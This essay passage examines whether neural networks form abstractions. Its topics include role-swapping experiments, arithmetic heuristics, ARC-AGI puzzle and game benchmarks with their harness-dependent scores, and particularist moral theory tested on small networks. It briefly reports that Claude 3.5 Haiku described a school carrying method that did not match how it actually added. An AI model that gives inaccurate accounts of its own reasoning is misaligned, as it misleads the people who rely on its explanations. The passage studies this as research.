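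Li and Webb measured how much the networks relied on roles by swapping them. They averaged the network's activity at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. Because the words were the same, they mostly cancelled out, and the difference between the two averages represented the difference in role. To turn an ABA prompt into an ABB one internally, they changed the activity $z$ at the third word in every layer:

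$$z \;\leftarrow\; z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

Here $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$ are the two averages. Li and Webb kept the words in the prompt the same and counted how often the network gave the answer that the other rule required, which they called the flip rate. A high flip rate means that one internal state stands for the role across many different words and that the answer depends on it.

| Training | Flip rate | Did the network solve new prompts of the familiar kind? |
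|---|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% | No |
| 100,000 examples | 100% | Yes |
| 100 words, two rules | 5% | Yes |
| 100 words, ten rules | 95% | Yes |
| Any word can have either role | 98% | Yes |
| Every word always has the same role | Near 0% | Yes |

The network trained on only 200 examples memorised them, as did the networks trained on random labels. The networks with a low flip rate that could solve new prompts are more interesting.

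A network trained on a vocabulary of 100 words might not need roles, because it could learn separately which rule each example follows. Those words make 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 different ABA and ABB examples, so each would appear about 100 times in 2 million training prompts. With 10,000 words there are about 200 million possible examples, and the training set could include at most one in a hundred. The ten rules also used longer patterns, some with three different words, so even 100 words make about 3 million possible examples. With so many possible examples, comparing the words in each one is much easier than remembering them all. Li and Webb don't establish exactly what the networks with small vocabularies did instead of using roles, but they describe it as a statistical solution.

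When Li and Webb kept training these networks long after they had reached high accuracy, the flip rate rose sharply, much as Nanda's network moved from memorising to using circles. With a 50-word vocabulary, the usual network needed about 6.5 times as long to develop roles as to reach 95 per cent accuracy. A much smaller network, with about half a million weights, learned the task more slowly but already had a flip rate of 96 per cent when it reached that accuracy. Li and Webb think it had too little capacity for the statistical solution. This fits the formal arguments that limited memory favours abstraction, and it suggests that a network with more capacity can take longer to abstract.

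### Right answers without the role

In the last row of the table, half the words appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B, so the third word was enough to identify the rule. If "lamp" was always an A-word, an example ending in "lamp" had to be ABA, and the network did not need to check whether "lamp" had appeared earlier. The network was right nearly every time on new prompts with these fixed roles.

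Li and Webb then swapped the two halves of the vocabulary, so that A-words took role B and B-words took role A. The rules stayed the same, so the swap would not have affected a network that compared words. But the networks trained with 100 words and fixed roles could no longer do the task.

This is probably the clearest known case of a network succeeding without the abstraction people would expect it to use. The low flip rate alone does not show this, because the swap changes activity only at the third word. A network that computed the rule at a later word could have a low flip rate and still represent the rule. Failure on the reversed prompts makes that much less likely, because a network with a general representation of the rule should have handled them correctly.

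The evidence has two weaknesses. For the networks trained with fixed roles, Li and Webb measured the flip rate on reversed prompts, which these networks already got wrong, so the rate is weaker evidence of how they handled familiar prompts. Also, the 5 per cent and 98 per cent in the table both seem to come from networks with two rules, 100 words and no fixed roles. The networks with the higher rate had more training data, but Li and Webb don't explain the difference.

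The network with fixed roles still abstracted in other ways. If it gave the same answer after any A-word, it grouped 50 words together, and it may well have had an internal state for that group. It lacked only the role that a word gets from its relation to the other words in the example. It did a single narrow task and failed when that task changed in a simple way, so it doesn't meet the working definition of intelligence. Its failure shows that high accuracy on new cases is poor evidence of a general rule if the new cases have the same regularities as the old ones.

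Networks with a much larger vocabulary, however, solved the reversed prompts even when every word had kept one role throughout training. Learning the roles of thousands of words may have been harder for them than learning to compare three words.

### Roles without attention

Marcus and others had argued that a mind cannot reason as abstractly as people do without built-in machinery for handling symbols. Transformers are not designed with such machinery, but their attention mechanism compares words with each other, which might be a start towards it. Li and Webb therefore removed or replaced parts of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols. Two of the altered versions still had a flip rate of 100 per cent, and a third averaged about 90 per cent.

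Li and Webb also trained a plain network with no attention, which received all the words at once as one long list of numbers. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Like the transformer, it did badly on reversed prompts when trained on a small vocabulary with fixed roles. How the plain network represents roles is still unknown. Because it has no separate place for each word, they had to apply the swap to its whole internal state, which makes the test less specific than in a transformer.

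Results were similar on another task, in which a network read two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", followed by "Bob", and had to answer "tall". Both the transformer and the plain network learned to mark which pair a name belonged to, and swapping that mark changed the answer. For the transformer, the swap changed the answer in 100 per cent of cases, but this fell to 44 per cent when some words were used only as names and others only as descriptions.

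These results support Marcus's view that general rules need something like variables, but they are evidence against the view that the variables must be built in. For small networks on simple tasks, varied training data mattered more than design. Li and Webb leave open whether this is also true of large models trained on many kinds of text.

### Responses to particular things and operations on anything

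In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Shea (2021) offers a way to describe the difference between the networks with and without roles. A computation is content-specific if the system has learned separately what to do with each kind of input, so learning that "lamp" means ABA doesn't help the network with "coat". A computation is non-content-specific if the system treats all inputs by a common principle, such as copying whichever word came first.

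Shea sees advantages in both the general kind of computation and learned responses to particular inputs. The learned responses are fast, and he thinks people use them for much of what they do without deliberating. But they take a lot of training, and learning a new one can damage the old ones. He thinks human concepts connect the two kinds of computation, so that people can recognise a dog at once and also reason about dogs in general.

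He also describes machines that combine a network with a growing store of individual cases. One such program, designed to play video games, records each state of the screen, what it did and how well the game went afterwards. When it meets a new state, it averages the results of the most similar stored ones, as a nearest-neighbour learner might, so it can learn from a single experience. A network gradually learns from the rewards which screens count as similar, so a designer doesn't have to decide.

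### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Large models do not seem to solve arithmetic with one general method of the kind that Llama's role variables suggest. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68 in a single step. They replaced the activity of individual units to see which ones affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each later layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to get most answers right.

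Most of these units followed simple rules of thumb. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made every answer in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when one of the numbers fell within a certain range or when the numbers formed some other simple pattern. None could find the answer alone, but if one unit makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers ending in 8 and a third for answers below 165, only 158 is made more likely by all three.

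Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with rules of thumb rather than a general algorithm, like the column subtraction that children learn, or a memorised list of sums. They classified 91 per cent of the most important units as following such rules, and found that rules of this kind explained most of the model's accuracy from early in training.

A unit of this type still abstracts. It is an invariant representation, because it responds in the same way to hundreds of different subtractions and its activity affects the answer. On this account, the models lacked a single method that works for any two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that the model processes as one symbol, which for Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000, so the rules they found may not apply to larger numbers.

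Kantamneni and Tegmark later found more order in these calculations. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reported that three language models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied, represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral. The models appear to add by combining positions on the helix, much as Nanda's network combined angles. This account and that of Nikankin and colleagues may describe the same process at different levels, since a unit that responds to part of the helix would become active for numbers in a certain range or with a certain last digit.

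In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of an answer therefore does not always describe how it produced that answer.

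All these findings concern answers that a model gives in one step. A model that writes out a column subtraction line by line can follow a general procedure, even if it uses rules of thumb for each pair of digits.

### Tangled representations

Two networks can produce the same output but be organised very differently inside, as Kumar and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper on what they call fractured, entangled representations. They started with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by calculating the colour at every point. The researchers then used gradient descent, the usual method, to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

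The trained networks reproduced the pictures almost perfectly. But in the network that people had bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without altering the rest of the face, whereas in the trained network it tended to distort several parts of the picture at once. The bred network also used the skull's symmetry, while the trained one seemed to work out the two sides separately. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled if it mixes things that should vary independently.

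Fractured representation is a different problem from superposition, which is what usually makes language models hard to read. Sawant and Krejčí describe how a model in superposition fits many features into fewer units, so that one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A feature spread over many units in this way can still be a single feature that the model uses wherever it applies. Researchers have tools that can often separate such a feature from the others, but a fractured representation has no single feature to recover.

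If large models are often fractured in this way, they could have many invariant representations and still do badly with new combinations, because what they learned about one case would not carry over to similar ones. Kumar and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about large models, and their direct evidence comes from very small networks that each drew a single picture. A network that has to reproduce only one skull does not need to represent the mouth separately from the rest of the face, just as Li and Webb's networks had little need to represent roles when each word always had the same one.

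## Tests of abstract reasoning in current AI models

Companies seldom let outsiders examine or change the internal states of their most capable AI models, so most evidence about whether these models abstract comes from tests. A high score is good evidence of abstraction only if the model had no easier way to get it.

Models learn from huge collections of text that may include published puzzles and their solutions, so the makers of the better tests keep some puzzles secret. Models can still solve secret puzzles by using shortcuts, which are regularities that happen to give the right answer in the cases tested. Li and Webb's networks relied on a shortcut when every word always had the same role. To detect one, researchers need cases in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, or some other evidence of how the model found its answer.

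### Puzzles with coloured grids

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a typical puzzle, the first grid contains several shapes, and the second is the same but without the top and bottom shapes. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry.

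In 2021, no program was good at such tasks. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the main approaches and concluded that no AI system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions. Her standard was demanding. People who know what a bridge is can also understand a bridge loan or the bridge of a song, and can use one leg to make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table. Image recognition systems could label a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge but could not extend the concept in any of these ways.

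Mitchell also described a program that solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard version of Raven's matrices. People had already divided the pictures into objects for it, and programmers had listed the properties and relations it should look for. These people therefore did much of the abstraction, as AlphaZero's designers did when they gave it a representation of the chessboard.

Her judgement was still fair two years later. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that the language model GPT-4 got 25 per cent right on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles of the same type, while people got 91 per cent. Scores then rose quickly. The best program in a 2024 contest on ARC-AGI-1 reached about 54 per cent, and a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 model soon reached 88 per cent on a similar set. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5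 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of test made up of small computer games. According to *Memento 3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press keys or click, but starts without knowing what these actions do or what the goal is. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what would count as winning, and plan how to get there. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents these as four separate abilities that the games test.

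Later levels of the games combine the mechanics of earlier ones in new ways, so the games test recombinable concepts better than single puzzles do. *Schema* (2026) reports that there are 135 games, of which 25 are public.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

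up to a maximum slightly above 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1 per cent on the level. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so a model that finishes only the first three levels at human speed scores 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent. A very low score can therefore mean that a model finished some levels slowly.

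When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the highest-scoring model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back.

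### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. With it, the model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing what the model remembers. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and shortens the record when it grows too long, a step known as compaction.

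Memory between moves made more difference than the amount of reasoning about each move. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings. The true effect on that model may be smaller, because 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, while the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold improvement. The two scores may therefore come from different sets of games.

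A harness can also contain knowledge about a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's builders knew and 0 per cent on one they did not. On the familiar game, the builders had already done the abstracting for the model. Chollet considers such harnesses unfair but accepts general settings that a company did not develop for the test and offers to all its customers. By that standard, Astra's 99.9 per cent is a valid result for the model together with its memory system, and the 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models.

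OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. ARC-AGI-3 can measure little further improvement in newer models, at least with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

### Asking models for the rule

Mitchell's research group tested whether high scores on grid puzzles come from the abstractions the puzzles' designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which cover 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". For each puzzle, the model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with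 all the examples, or inconsistent with them. They did the same with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. The models received each colour as a number from 0 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and take the second, or the only one if there is just one. Both rules give 5 for the row 2 5 8, but in the row 8 2 5 the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule happened to give the right answer in the actual puzzle.

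The table shows the results when the models received the grids as text and could write and run computer programs.

| Solver | Right grids | Share of right grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The human score is lower than the 91 per cent from 2023 because Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts. On that measure, o3 did slightly better than people, but it was much more likely to be right for an unintended reason. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

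The comparison favours people in some ways. They saw pictures, so they could not have used the colour numbers as a shortcut, and about 19 per cent of the rules they gave with right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those rules raises the human figure from 7 to 9 per cent, still well below the models'. The models were also inconsistent. When Beger and colleagues ran a sample of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same class every time in only just over half of cases.

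A stated rule may not describe how the model found its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows. Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the stated rules in more than 90 per cent of the cases examined. The rules were therefore probably not just made up afterwards, though two different methods can produce the same grid.

Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced only 29 per cent of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in a picture, so they could understand a rule and still fail to apply it.

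### A larger set of puzzles for newer models

Beger and colleagues did not test any models newer than these three. The closest follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), describes a program that generates puzzles and uses it to make 1,600 new ones for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has ten test grids, which gives a shortcut more chances to fail. The paper tests models with public weights and examines their internal states instead of the rules they state.

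The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right, but no model got all ten grids right in more than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model either applied a puzzle's rule perfectly or got every grid wrong, these two percentages would be the same. If it had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each grid right, it would complete only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. The actual results lie between these two cases. Shortcuts that work on only some grids would help explain this, and so would occasional errors in applying the correct rule. A model that applied the correct rule but had an independent 10 per cent chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

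Mondorf and colleagues found that the models' internal activity grouped puzzles by operations, such as moving, removing or recolouring, much more than by the concepts the designers had used to sort them, such as "inside and outside". Puzzles that involve moving an object tended to produce similar activity even when their rules and assigned concepts differed. The activity therefore reflected something that different puzzles share, but the grouping alone does not show that this activity affects the models' answers.

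### Abstraction, search or memory

These results are consistent with at least three explanations of high scores. The models may form abstractions like people's, they may form different ones, or they may rely on memory and search on a scale that no person could manage.

Search can solve many small games without much understanding. A program can record every screen it has seen and try each untested action until something works. An early version of ARC-AGI-3 allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Under the present scoring, such a program would score only 0.01 per cent if it needed 5,000 actions where a person needs 50. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, so it can't have been trying actions blindly. It may have searched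 through possible moves in its hidden reasoning, which doesn't count towards the score, but it would first have had to know what the moves would do.

Astra's notes suggest that it did know. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained. In another setup, where it could write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards when the game introduced them, and checked its predictions against what happened. These programs are world models, and extending an old one to cover guards is a good example of recombination.

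Memory is harder to rule out, because Opus 5 and Astra both came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so their makers could have trained them on similar games. The Decoder reports a test of Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on a genre of games, though two games are weak evidence. Knowledge of a genre is abstract, since it applies to games the model has never seen, but a model that fails on new combinations of rules applies that knowledge less flexibly than people do.

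Many of the unintended rules that Beger and colleagues found support the idea that models abstract differently. Claude's rule for the middle colour is an abstraction because it applies to any grid and ignores where the numbers are, although their position is the one thing that matters to a person. Whether a model's abstractions resemble ours matters for Mitchell's claim, which was about humanlike abstraction, but not for the question of whether an intelligent system can do without abstraction. High scores on grids and games show that her description of the AI systems of 2021 does not fit current models on those tasks, but neither test requires a model to extend a concept as far as people extend "bridge".

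Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by changing the puzzles in ways that affect only some solvers. If they changed the number assigned to each colour, a person's rule for the middle colour would still work, but Claude's would often fail. Shuffling the cells in a row would usually change the answer a person's rule gives, but not the answer Claude's gives. A model that had memorised puzzles should do worse after either change. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models also depend on the usual colour numbers in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

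For games, the most useful test would use familiar mechanics in combinations that do not appear in the training data. A model that searches would need many more actions as the number of possible combinations grew, and a model that had only memorised common combinations would fail. A model that still needed about as few actions as before would have concepts it could recombine, whether or not they were like ours. With open models, researchers could also copy the internal activity for "remove" into the model while it solves a recolouring puzzle, much as Yang and colleagues did with role variables, and see whether it starts removing objects.

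## Whether moral judgement needs general principles

The designer of a grid puzzle knows which rule solves it, so researchers can check whether a solver has found that rule. Ethics has no answer key, and philosophers disagree about whether good moral judgement depends on general principles, such as "keep your promises". Moral generalists hold that it does, and moral particularists hold that it does not. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, sets out his case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*.

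### When pleasure makes an act worse

Suppose a woman plays the piano on a hospital ward and the patients enjoy it. Their pleasure is a reason in favour of playing. Now suppose some teenagers torment a dog and post a video of it, and thousands of people enjoy watching. Most people would say the viewers' enjoyment makes what the teenagers did worse. Giving pleasure counts in favour of the first act and against the second.

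A generalist might reply that pleasure always counts in favour of an act, but that the dog's suffering outweighs it. If so, each additional viewer who enjoyed the video would make the act slightly better, and with enough viewers it might become right. A particularist avoids this result by saying that the pleasure counts against the act in this case.

Dancy calls this variability the holism of reasons, and he thinks it is just as common outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

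Holism counts against two kinds of principle. An absolute principle settles the verdict on every act of some type, for example by making all promise-breaking wrong. Under a contributory principle, a feature always counts in the same direction. Breaking a promise, for example, would always count against an act, but other features could outweigh it. Dancy separately objects that absolute principles leave no room for conflict. If one principle forbids all lies and another requires people to save lives whenever they can, a case in which only a lie will save a life shows that at least one of them is false. Yet a person in that position seems to have real reasons both to lie and not to lie.

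Contributory principles allow for such conflicts, so Dancy argues against them with counterexamples. Someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises may have no reason to keep that promise. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow is considerate, but being considerate does not make the act any better.

If reasons vary in this way, a person who assumes that a feature must matter now because it mattered before will sometimes misjudge. Dancy therefore thinks that a good judge learns from past cases what a feature *can* do, then looks at what it does in the present case. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker understands both without finding a shared core meaning. Dancy allows that some moral principles may be true, but he denies that sound judgement depends on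 them.

### Principles with the exceptions written in

A simple formula shows what is missing from this argument. Let $p$ be the amount of pleasure an act gives, and let $m$ be 1 if the pleasure is in somebody's suffering and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the pleasure adds the following value to the act:

$$v = p(1-2m)$$

For the piano, $m$ is 0 and the pleasure adds $p$. For the video, $m$ is 1 and the pleasure subtracts $p$. Pleasure can therefore count for or against an act, as holists say, but the formula is still a general principle.

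The generalist philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they argue that even Kant, the most famous defender of moral principles, treated happiness this way. On their reading, he thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act and the happiness are consistent with the moral law.

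Dancy replies that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. A promise gives someone a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or somebody forced them to promise, and so on. He adds that even a complete list would not be a reason. If you promised to meet a friend for lunch, the promise is your reason for going. The fact that nobody forced you to make it is only an enabling condition, which allows the promise to be a reason.

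That distinction is useful, but it concerns which part of the principle should be called the reason. Someone with the complete list of exceptions could still use it to work out when promises count. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a finite list exists. Examples alone can't settle that, because each new exception could be the next item on a finite list or a sign that the list never ends.

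### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that moral judgements follow a pattern, without trying to list any exceptions. They start with how ordinary facts affect these judgements. We might hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong, then hear that breaking it saved a life and judge the act right. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way.

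The argument then runs as follows:

1. People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They go on to apply these words to acts they have never met before, and they don't do so at random.
3. They could not do this if right acts had no pattern in common that could be described in ordinary, non-moral terms.
4. So there is such a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

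The third step matters most. If moral verdicts were as arbitrary as the random photograph labels that networks memorised, knowing the verdicts on some acts would not help anyone judge others.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept everything Dancy says about pleasure, because their pattern may involve features that count for an act in one case and against it in another. The pattern could also be very different from a textbook principle. A capital "A" and a small "a" have little in common as shapes, yet children learn to read both. Right acts might likewise fall into several groups, each with its own kind of unity.

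People might still carry over a measure of similarity from old cases instead of a rule. Someone who judged each new act by its likeness to remembered ones, as exemplar theories say people sort objects, would never need to consult a principle. One could rewrite the remembered cases and the measure of similarity as a single rule, but that rule might be as long as the person's moral memory, and nobody could teach it or appeal to it in an argument.

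The argument also applies only to cases that people judge successfully. Nearly everyone can tell that tormenting a dog is wrong, so cases like that probably share a pattern. The argument gives less reason to expect a pattern among the cases that have divided thoughtful people for centuries.

Dancy answered that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning requires stated rules, but it doesn't address the claim that there must be a pattern, because a network can't generalise without one either.

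### A pattern that outsiders cannot see

The philosopher John McDowell, whose work influenced many particularists, suggests that the pattern may be visible only to people who share a moral outlook. Visiting a sick neighbour, keeping quiet about a friend's mistake and refusing to lend money to a gambler can all be kind. An outsider who knew every physical fact about these acts, but didn't care about what kind people care about, might not see why they belong together or which other acts belong with them. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless at the level of plain description.

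The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this claim. In the weaker version, no plain description is part of what "kind" means. Someone who already knew which acts were kind might still study them and find a description that fits them all, as chemists discovered what all samples of water have in common. In the stronger version, no such description exists. That would defeat the pattern argument, but the meaning of "kind" cannot establish it.

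People who share the outlook also have to judge from what they see and hear. Their finite brains turn this information into verdicts, so the verdicts must follow a pattern that someone could in principle describe. But the description might have to include much of their upbringing and feelings. It would also tell us only how those people judge, and they may be wrong. McDowell's reply therefore makes it doubtful that anyone could extract a usable principle from the pattern, but it doesn't show that there is no pattern.

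### What a wise judge has to know

McKeever and Ridge go further and argue that moral wisdom, the ability to judge reliably even in unfamiliar circumstances, requires principles. They argue that such judgement is possible only if a finite number of features can be reasons, and a finite number of conditions can cancel or restore their force in regular ways.

A person needs only a default principle to know that a particular act is wrong, such as that causing pain counts against an act unless something interferes. But a wise person must be able to tell in any new case whether something interferes. McKeever and Ridge think this requires at least an implicit grasp of principles that cover all the exceptions. The wise person need not recite these principles, just as people can reason logically without treating the laws of logic as extra premises.

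How much this proves depends on how wise people can be. Several critics reply that moral wisdom may be a skill that works widely but fails in completely unfamiliar situations. Medicine offers some support for this. When machines could first keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, many thoughtful people did not know whether it was right to switch the machines off. A skill with such limits requires only default principles and some experience of how they fail. Dancy can accept most of this, since he agrees that some features count for or against an action unless something explains why they don't.

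### What particularists still treat as the same

A person has to recognise pleasure in both the piano playing and the video to say that it counts for one and against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holism depends on features that can recur. The fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it on one occasion but not on another only if different remarks can be funny. A particularist who sees pleasure as relevant has therefore grouped different cases together.

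Particularism is compatible with all three senses of abstraction. A judge who calls many different acts wrong gives them a shared response. The judge may also have an internal state that represents suffering, whether a child is crying or a dog is limping. Such a state can be an invariant representation even if it does not always push behaviour in the same direction. In the formula above, $p$ measures the same thing in both cases, but its effect depends on $m$.

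Dancy's account even seems to require concepts that can be recombined. He says that someone who understands cruelty can see what difference it makes in situations quite unlike those they have met. That means applying a familiar concept to a new case and combining it with whatever else matters there. Dancy denies that a feature must always have the same moral effect, which is a much narrower claim than denying that moral judgement needs abstraction.

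A more extreme particularist could say that features don't tend to count for or against an action until they appear together in a particular case. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Marcello Guarini objects that such a person could never use old cases to judge new ones. We would have to store each verdict separately, which would make us "massive lookup tables".

### Networks that learned from short cases

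Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, also tested Dancy's suggestion about neural networks, using a network that learned to judge simple cases without receiving any moral principles. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that the network learned from 22 cases and then judged 38 others. Jack killing Jill counted as permissible in a case where innocent lives are saved, but not in one where he makes a lot of money.

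The network did relatively well on the new cases, but it could become biased if the training set did not include matching cases for Jack and Jill. It might then judge the same act differently depending on which of them did it. The network had no rule for ignoring who was acting, and it could learn to do so only from examples in which the actor made no difference.

Guarini trained the network in the 2013 paper on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Each case specified who acted, whether they killed the other person or allowed them to die, and some of six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network received a case one phrase at a time, and 24 internal units stored what it had received so far. It learned much faster when it was trained to output a verdict as the case came in, instead of only at the end.

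Some of the cases resembled a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought you may disconnect yourself, and argued from this that abortion is permissible after rape. In the training set, allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden was permissible, but killing someone for the same purpose was not. The network was trained on only four examples of each type, but it classified all 66 test cases of these types accordingly.

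To find out how the network classified cases, Guarini gave it parts of them. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, though it had never been given that sentence without a motive or consequence. When he replaced the act with a meaningless input and added that it brought freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. It therefore seemed to count killing against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour, and to give killing more weight.

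The states of the 24 units fitted this explanation. Along the direction in which the states varied most, killing and revenge generally moved a case towards the impermissible ones, while self-defence and relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible ones. Training did not specify which cases were alike. But Guarini did not change these internal states to see how the verdicts changed, so there is only indirect evidence that they are invariant representations of features such as killing.

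He concludes that the network had learned contributory standards, although nobody had stated them. This counts against Dancy's hope that networks would support particularism, but the evidence is limited. If the training verdicts included no reversals like that of pleasure, nothing in the training would have taught the network any. It was also given phrases such as "freedom from imposed burden", so it never had to recognise a burden in a real situation. A person had done that part of the abstracting, as people had for the planning programs that Brooks criticised. The network's world, with two people, two acts and 14 motives and consequences, was also much simpler than the one in which people make moral judgements.

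### Changing a verdict

Guarini concluded in 2006 that a network might classify cases without principles, but that "reclassification is more problematic". Suppose someone thinks you may disconnect yourself from Thomson's violinist but that abortion after rape is wrong. Comparing the cases may lead them to change one of these verdicts. They first have to notice that the cases are alike in an important way, and then ask whether the difference between killing and letting die justifies different verdicts. If they decide that it doesn't, they may have to change their minds about other cases too.

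The network did none of this. It judged one case at a time and, as Wallach reports, could not give reasons for its verdicts. More training could have changed those verdicts, but the trainer would have decided what needed changing.

Guarini measured how close the network's internal state for each case was to those for the permissible and impermissible groups, allowing for how spread out each group was. Killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases, although the network had judged it impermissible. A second system that detected this mismatch might reconsider the verdict, as some of Thomson's readers did. Nobody had built that second system, and Guarini accepts that a different measure of distance might give different results.

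Dancy could answer that people revise their judgements by comparing cases, without an exceptionless principle. Thomson's readers only have to ask whether killing matters in these two cases. But even that question requires a recombinable concept of killing, because readers have to think about killing separately from either case and consider what difference it makes in each.

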